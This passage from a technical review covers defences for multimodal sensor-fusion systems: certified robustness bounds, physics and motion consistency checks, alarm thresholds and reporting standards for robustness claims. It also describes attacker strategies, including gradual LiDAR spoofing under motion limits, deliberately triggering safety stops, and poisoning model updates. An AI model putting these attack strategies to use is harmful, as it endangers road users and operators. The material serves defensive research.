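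A rejected version of the defence shows more clearly the risk of testing only against the kind of attack used in training. It penalised the size of the features as well as the gradients. Against attacks on the features, it scored 72.8% to 75.8%, better than the version the researchers chose, but against attacks on the inputs it scored only 2.8% to 29.5%.

Training on attacks against only one modality can also make a system less robust to attacks on other modalities. Li and colleagues describe work in which this happened and the proposed remedy was to train against attacks on several modalities. That takes more computation and still leaves out attacks nobody has described.

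### What a certificate for fused inputs covers

A certificate is a proof that no harmful input exists within a stated budget, and it replaces the search for one. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) present *MMCert*, which they call the first certified defence for multimodal models. It treats each modality as a collection of elements, such as pixels, 3D points or short pieces of sound. It draws a small random sample from every modality, classifies the samples together, repeats this many times, and gives the most common answer.

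Suppose the attacker alters $r_i$ of the $n_i$ elements in modality $i$, and each sample contains $k_i$ of them. The share of samples that contain no altered element is

$$Q = \prod_i \binom{n_i-r_i}{k_i}\Big/\binom{n_i}{k_i}$$

Those samples produce the same answers as before. At worst, the attacker turns every other sample from the leading answer $A$ to the runner-up $B$. Apart from a small rounding term, the answer therefore cannot change if

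$$p_A - p_B \ge 2(1-Q)$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the shares of samples that gave each answer before the attack. The theorem also covers added and deleted elements, with a slightly different formula.

The table applies the condition to a system in which every modality has 10,000 elements, each sample contains 50 from each modality, and all the samples agree before the attack.

| Modalities under attack | Elements the attacker may alter in each |
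|---|---|
| 1 | 137 |
| 2 | 68 |
| 3 | 45 |

Adding modalities that the attacker can't alter leaves the limit at 137 and may help the samples agree. If the attacker can alter every added modality too, the limit for each one falls.

Within these limits, the proof covers any attack, including coordinated ones, however the attacker produces it. But 68 pixels is only slightly more than an eight-by-eight square. Sound that blurs the whole image even slightly changes nearly every pixel, so the certificate doesn't apply.

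Wang and colleagues tested the method on road segmentation, which labels the parts of an image that show road, and on recognising emotions from video and sound. The method gave better guarantees than an earlier certificate designed for one modality. However, sampling discards information, and the model must run once for every sample. With ten images a second and 100 samples from each, it must run 1,000 times a second.

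Sampling can also destroy the evidence the model needs. Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, studied filters for posts whose picture and text are harmless separately but harmful together. MMCert-style sampling certified none of the examples, whatever share of the input they kept.

Their own method adds random noise to the image and random changes to the text, then averages the filter's decisions. It certifies the filter against a limited number of changed words or word pieces together with a limited Euclidean change to the image. They also proved that separate certificates for image and text cannot in general be combined. For example, suppose a filter's score is 10 points above its threshold and an attacker can remove 6 points through either input. The filter withstands an attack on either input alone,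 but a joint attack removes 12 points and succeeds.

These budgets are small too. If only the image changes, the guaranteed radius is

$$r = \sigma\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\Phi^{-1}(\tau)\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, $p$ is how often the filter flags the noisy input, $\tau$ is the share of flags needed to block a post, and $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p = 0.9$ and $\tau = 0.5$, the radius is 0.64. Spread evenly over a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, that is less than half a brightness level out of 255. A lower $\tau$ enlarges the radius, but the filter then blocks more harmless posts. Allowing changes to the text can only shrink it.

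Delattre and colleagues mention COMMIT, a method that certifies sensor-fusion systems against geometric transformations such as turning or shifting. It covers some changes that defeat guarantees based on the number of altered pixels, but not an arbitrary printed pattern. Jain and colleagues conclude that certifying a multimodal language model from input to answer remains difficult, and that current certificates are better suited to its separate perception components.

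### Checks against physics, motion and time

A designer can also check sensor data against facts about the world that the system doesn't have to learn from training data. A solid car blocks laser pulses, so LiDAR points directly behind its body are inconsistent with a car being there. A car that appears to jump five metres between two scans a tenth of a second apart would have to be moving at 180 km/h. These checks don't depend on how the attacker produced the false data, so they are useful against unforeseen attacks.

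They do depend on the false data breaking the rule. If a motion check accepts any acceleration up to $a$, an attacker who starts from an object's true position and speed can shift its apparent position over a time $t$ by as much as

$$\Delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\,a\,t^2$$

An acceleration limit of 8 metres per second squared still lets an attacker shift a measured position by one metre after half a second and 16 metres after two seconds. The check forces the attacker to keep the attack going, but a patient attacker can still do serious harm. The LiDAR spoofing experiments support this, because gradually moving false points got through a tracker, as do the satellite positioning experiments, where false positions eventually caused a navigation filter to reject the correct sensor.

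Comparing LiDAR with radar could catch some gradual attacks. If false LiDAR points make the car ahead appear to pull away at 5 metres per second, a radar reading that shows no change in speed contradicts them. The frustum experiments did not include this check, so its value against those attacks is only inferred. An attacker who also falsified the radar's speed reading would evade the check.

Timing checks make it harder for an attacker to coordinate two devices, but they do not make it harder to mislead both sensors with a single object. A stricter time limit would catch more mismatches but also reject more genuine data. Khan and Hasan note that the LiDAR in the KITTI recordings takes about 100 milliseconds to complete one scan.

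Zhou and colleagues recommend checking camera and radar data for consistency, estimating each sensor's reliability, and switching to the remaining sensors when one becomes badly degraded. They base these proposals on how existing models failed. They did not measure how well a system with these additions would resist the study's camera attacks, or attacks by someone who knows about the checks.

### Protection that does not require naming the attack

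A designer can add a sensor that observes the same fact but has different weaknesses. The new sensor adds routes of attack, costs money, and needs calibration and maintenance, so the designer should first ask which failures of the existing sensors it would reveal.

Another option is to limit how much one input can affect the result. Yang, Wei and colleagues proved a bound for this, and *SAGG* (2026) extends that kind of bound to any number of modalities. Halving the influence of the attacked modality doubles the change that the system is guaranteed to withstand, provided the correct class keeps the same lead. Often the lead will not stay the same, because a less responsive modality may also contribute less to the right answer.

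Keeping inputs separate until late in the process can have a similar effect. In another experiment, Yang, Lin and colleagues had two models classify actions in short videos, using two to five frames from each, and attacked one frame. One model joined the frames before extracting features, while the other processed each frame separately and averaged the results.

| Frames | Joined early, one attacked | Processed separately, one attacked |
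|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16.3% | 46.9% |
| 3 | 20.8% | 62.0% |
| 4 | 20.0% | 66.7% |
| 5 | 22.5% | 67.0% |

Extra inputs clearly protected the system here, but they helped much more when the model kept them separate. With five frames, the model that averaged its results lost only 6.5 points to the attack. Averaging alone is not a reliable defence, since it scored 0% on the kitchen videos when one modality was under attack. A fixed cap on how much each input contributes would limit the effect of any attack on that input, including an unforeseen one.

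A cap can also suppress a correct warning. Suppose that at night the LiDAR gives strong evidence of a pedestrian, worth +10, while the camera and radar each contribute −2. The total of +6 is enough to detect the pedestrian. If the designer caps every contribution at 2.5, the total falls to −1.5 and the system misses the pedestrian.

Reducing an input's weight when its own model seems unsure may not help if a failed input still produces confident answers. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) found this problem in one of two systems it tested that combine text with tabular data. When the text failed, plain fusion and confidence-weighted fusion both had an error rate of 45.0%. A rule based on an estimate of each input's competence cut the error to 30.9%, close to the 29.4% achieved by always choosing the best single input, but it raised the error on clean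 data from 22.7% to 25.4%. On the other system, the competence rule did no better than plain fusion when the text failed. These failures were outages, but an attacker could deliberately make a false input look confident.

### Safe states, false alarms and forced stops

A system that can't tell which sensor is wrong may still detect that its sensors disagree. It can then slow down, stop, or hand over control to a person. This works even against a new attack, but only if the attack makes the sensors disagree. A check that compares only camera and LiDAR will miss a phantom object that appears in both.

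The comparison network for cars recognised clean inputs as clean 96.2% of the time. If a car raised an alarm whenever such a network wrongly found a disagreement, and made ten independent decisions a second, it would have a false alarm about every three seconds. (The network compares features at each position in the image, so the published rate does not translate directly into alarms per image.) Requiring several alarms in a row helps:

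| Consecutive alarms required | False alarms | Delay at ten decisions a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | one every 2.6 seconds | 0.1 seconds |
| 3 | two an hour | 0.3 seconds |
| 5 | one in 350 hours | 0.5 seconds |

At 50 km/h, a vehicle travels about seven metres in half a second. The true rates would also be worse, because real errors tend to persist. Glare that causes an error in one frame usually causes another in the next. On the kitchen videos, the comparison network wrongly found a disagreement in a third of the clean inputs, which is far too many false alarms for a system that stops a machine.

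Even with a low false-alarm rate, most alarms can be false. If a car faces a real attack once in 10,000 hours and has a false alarm once in 350 hours, there are about 29 false alarms for every attack. Drivers or operators may then learn to ignore the alarms.

An attacker may want the alarm. Suppose an unnecessary stop causes harm $H_{\text{stop}}$ and hitting a pedestrian causes harm $H_{\text{hit}}$. If stopping prevents the collision, a system that minimises expected harm stops whenever the probability of a pedestrian exceeds

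$$\frac{H_{\text{stop}}}{H_{\text{stop}}+H_{\text{hit}}}$$

If hitting a pedestrian is 1,000 times worse than stopping unnecessarily, the system should stop even when the probability that a pedestrian is present is only 0.1%. An attacker can then force a stop by creating just enough doubt to pass that threshold, without faking a convincing pedestrian, and corrupting one sensor may be enough. The radio interference that triggered a LiDAR's internal fault checks is a physical example of an attack that uses a safety mechanism against the system.

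Designers can reduce this risk by scaling the system's response to how uncertain it is. A car might first slow down and increase its following distance, then stop somewhere safe only if the sensors keep disagreeing. That limits the harm from a false alarm but gives a real attack more time to cause harm. A delivery robot can usually stop where it is, so it needs a different balance from a car in the fast lane of a motorway.

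### Updates after deployment

The kind of update that Dai, Xiang and colleagues call for has to resist the new attack and still protect against the old ones, because attackers can keep using those. Their proposal concerns image classifiers, and they do not test an update to a system with several sensors.

The time before an update matters more for a large fleet. If 10,000 cars each drive two hours a day and a repair takes a week, the cars spend 140,000 hours on the road with a known weakness. A company could disable the affected feature in the meantime, but that would make the car less useful and give attackers another way to cause disruption. The company also has to retest the whole system, because a change to one modality can weaken another, and any certificate for the old model does not apply to the new one.

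Updating a model can introduce an attack if the new training data is corrupted. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* describes such an attack on a classifier for Telegram data. As the attack became stronger, its success rate rose from 27.9% to 88.4%, while the classifier's validation accuracy also rose, from 73.3% to 89.3%. An engineer who approved updates on accuracy alone would have preferred the most heavily poisoned model. Changes in the model's explanations of its answers revealed the attack, but this evidence comes from a single task with no physical sensors.

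### What a robustness claim should report

Anyone who claims that a fused system is robust should report the perturbation budget, the attacker's knowledge, the score on clean data and, if the defence can raise an alarm, the false-alarm rate. They should also report five further results, because of the failures described above.

- **The weakest modality's score.** Odd-one-out fusion averaged 20.3% on actions over the three attacks, but 16.8% when the attacker chose the images. An attacker may also choose a different modality for each scene, so the strictest score counts an example as correct only if the system withstands an attack on every modality in turn.
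- **Joint attacks.** The report should include attacks that divide a budget unevenly between modalities, and attacks that make several modalities agree on the same false content. A defence can resist one of these and fail against the other. If the designers assume that only one sensor can be false, they should say why.
- **Adaptive attacks.** The attacker should be able to search against the finished system, including its comparison network, motion checks and alarms. The search should have several starting points and enough steps that further steps change little. One test should try to cause a wrong output without an alarm, and another should try to force an unnecessary stop.
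- **Kinds of attack held out of training.** It is not enough to change the number of search steps. A model trained on altered features should face altered inputs, and one trained on pixel changes should face patches, blur and false LiDAR points. The designers should list what they trained on, and ideally somebody else should choose the held-out attacks after they have finished.
- **Physical tests.** These should use real sensors and the complete system, with the vehicle moving if it will move in use. The report should give the distances, speeds, light and weather, and count failed attempts as well as successful ones.
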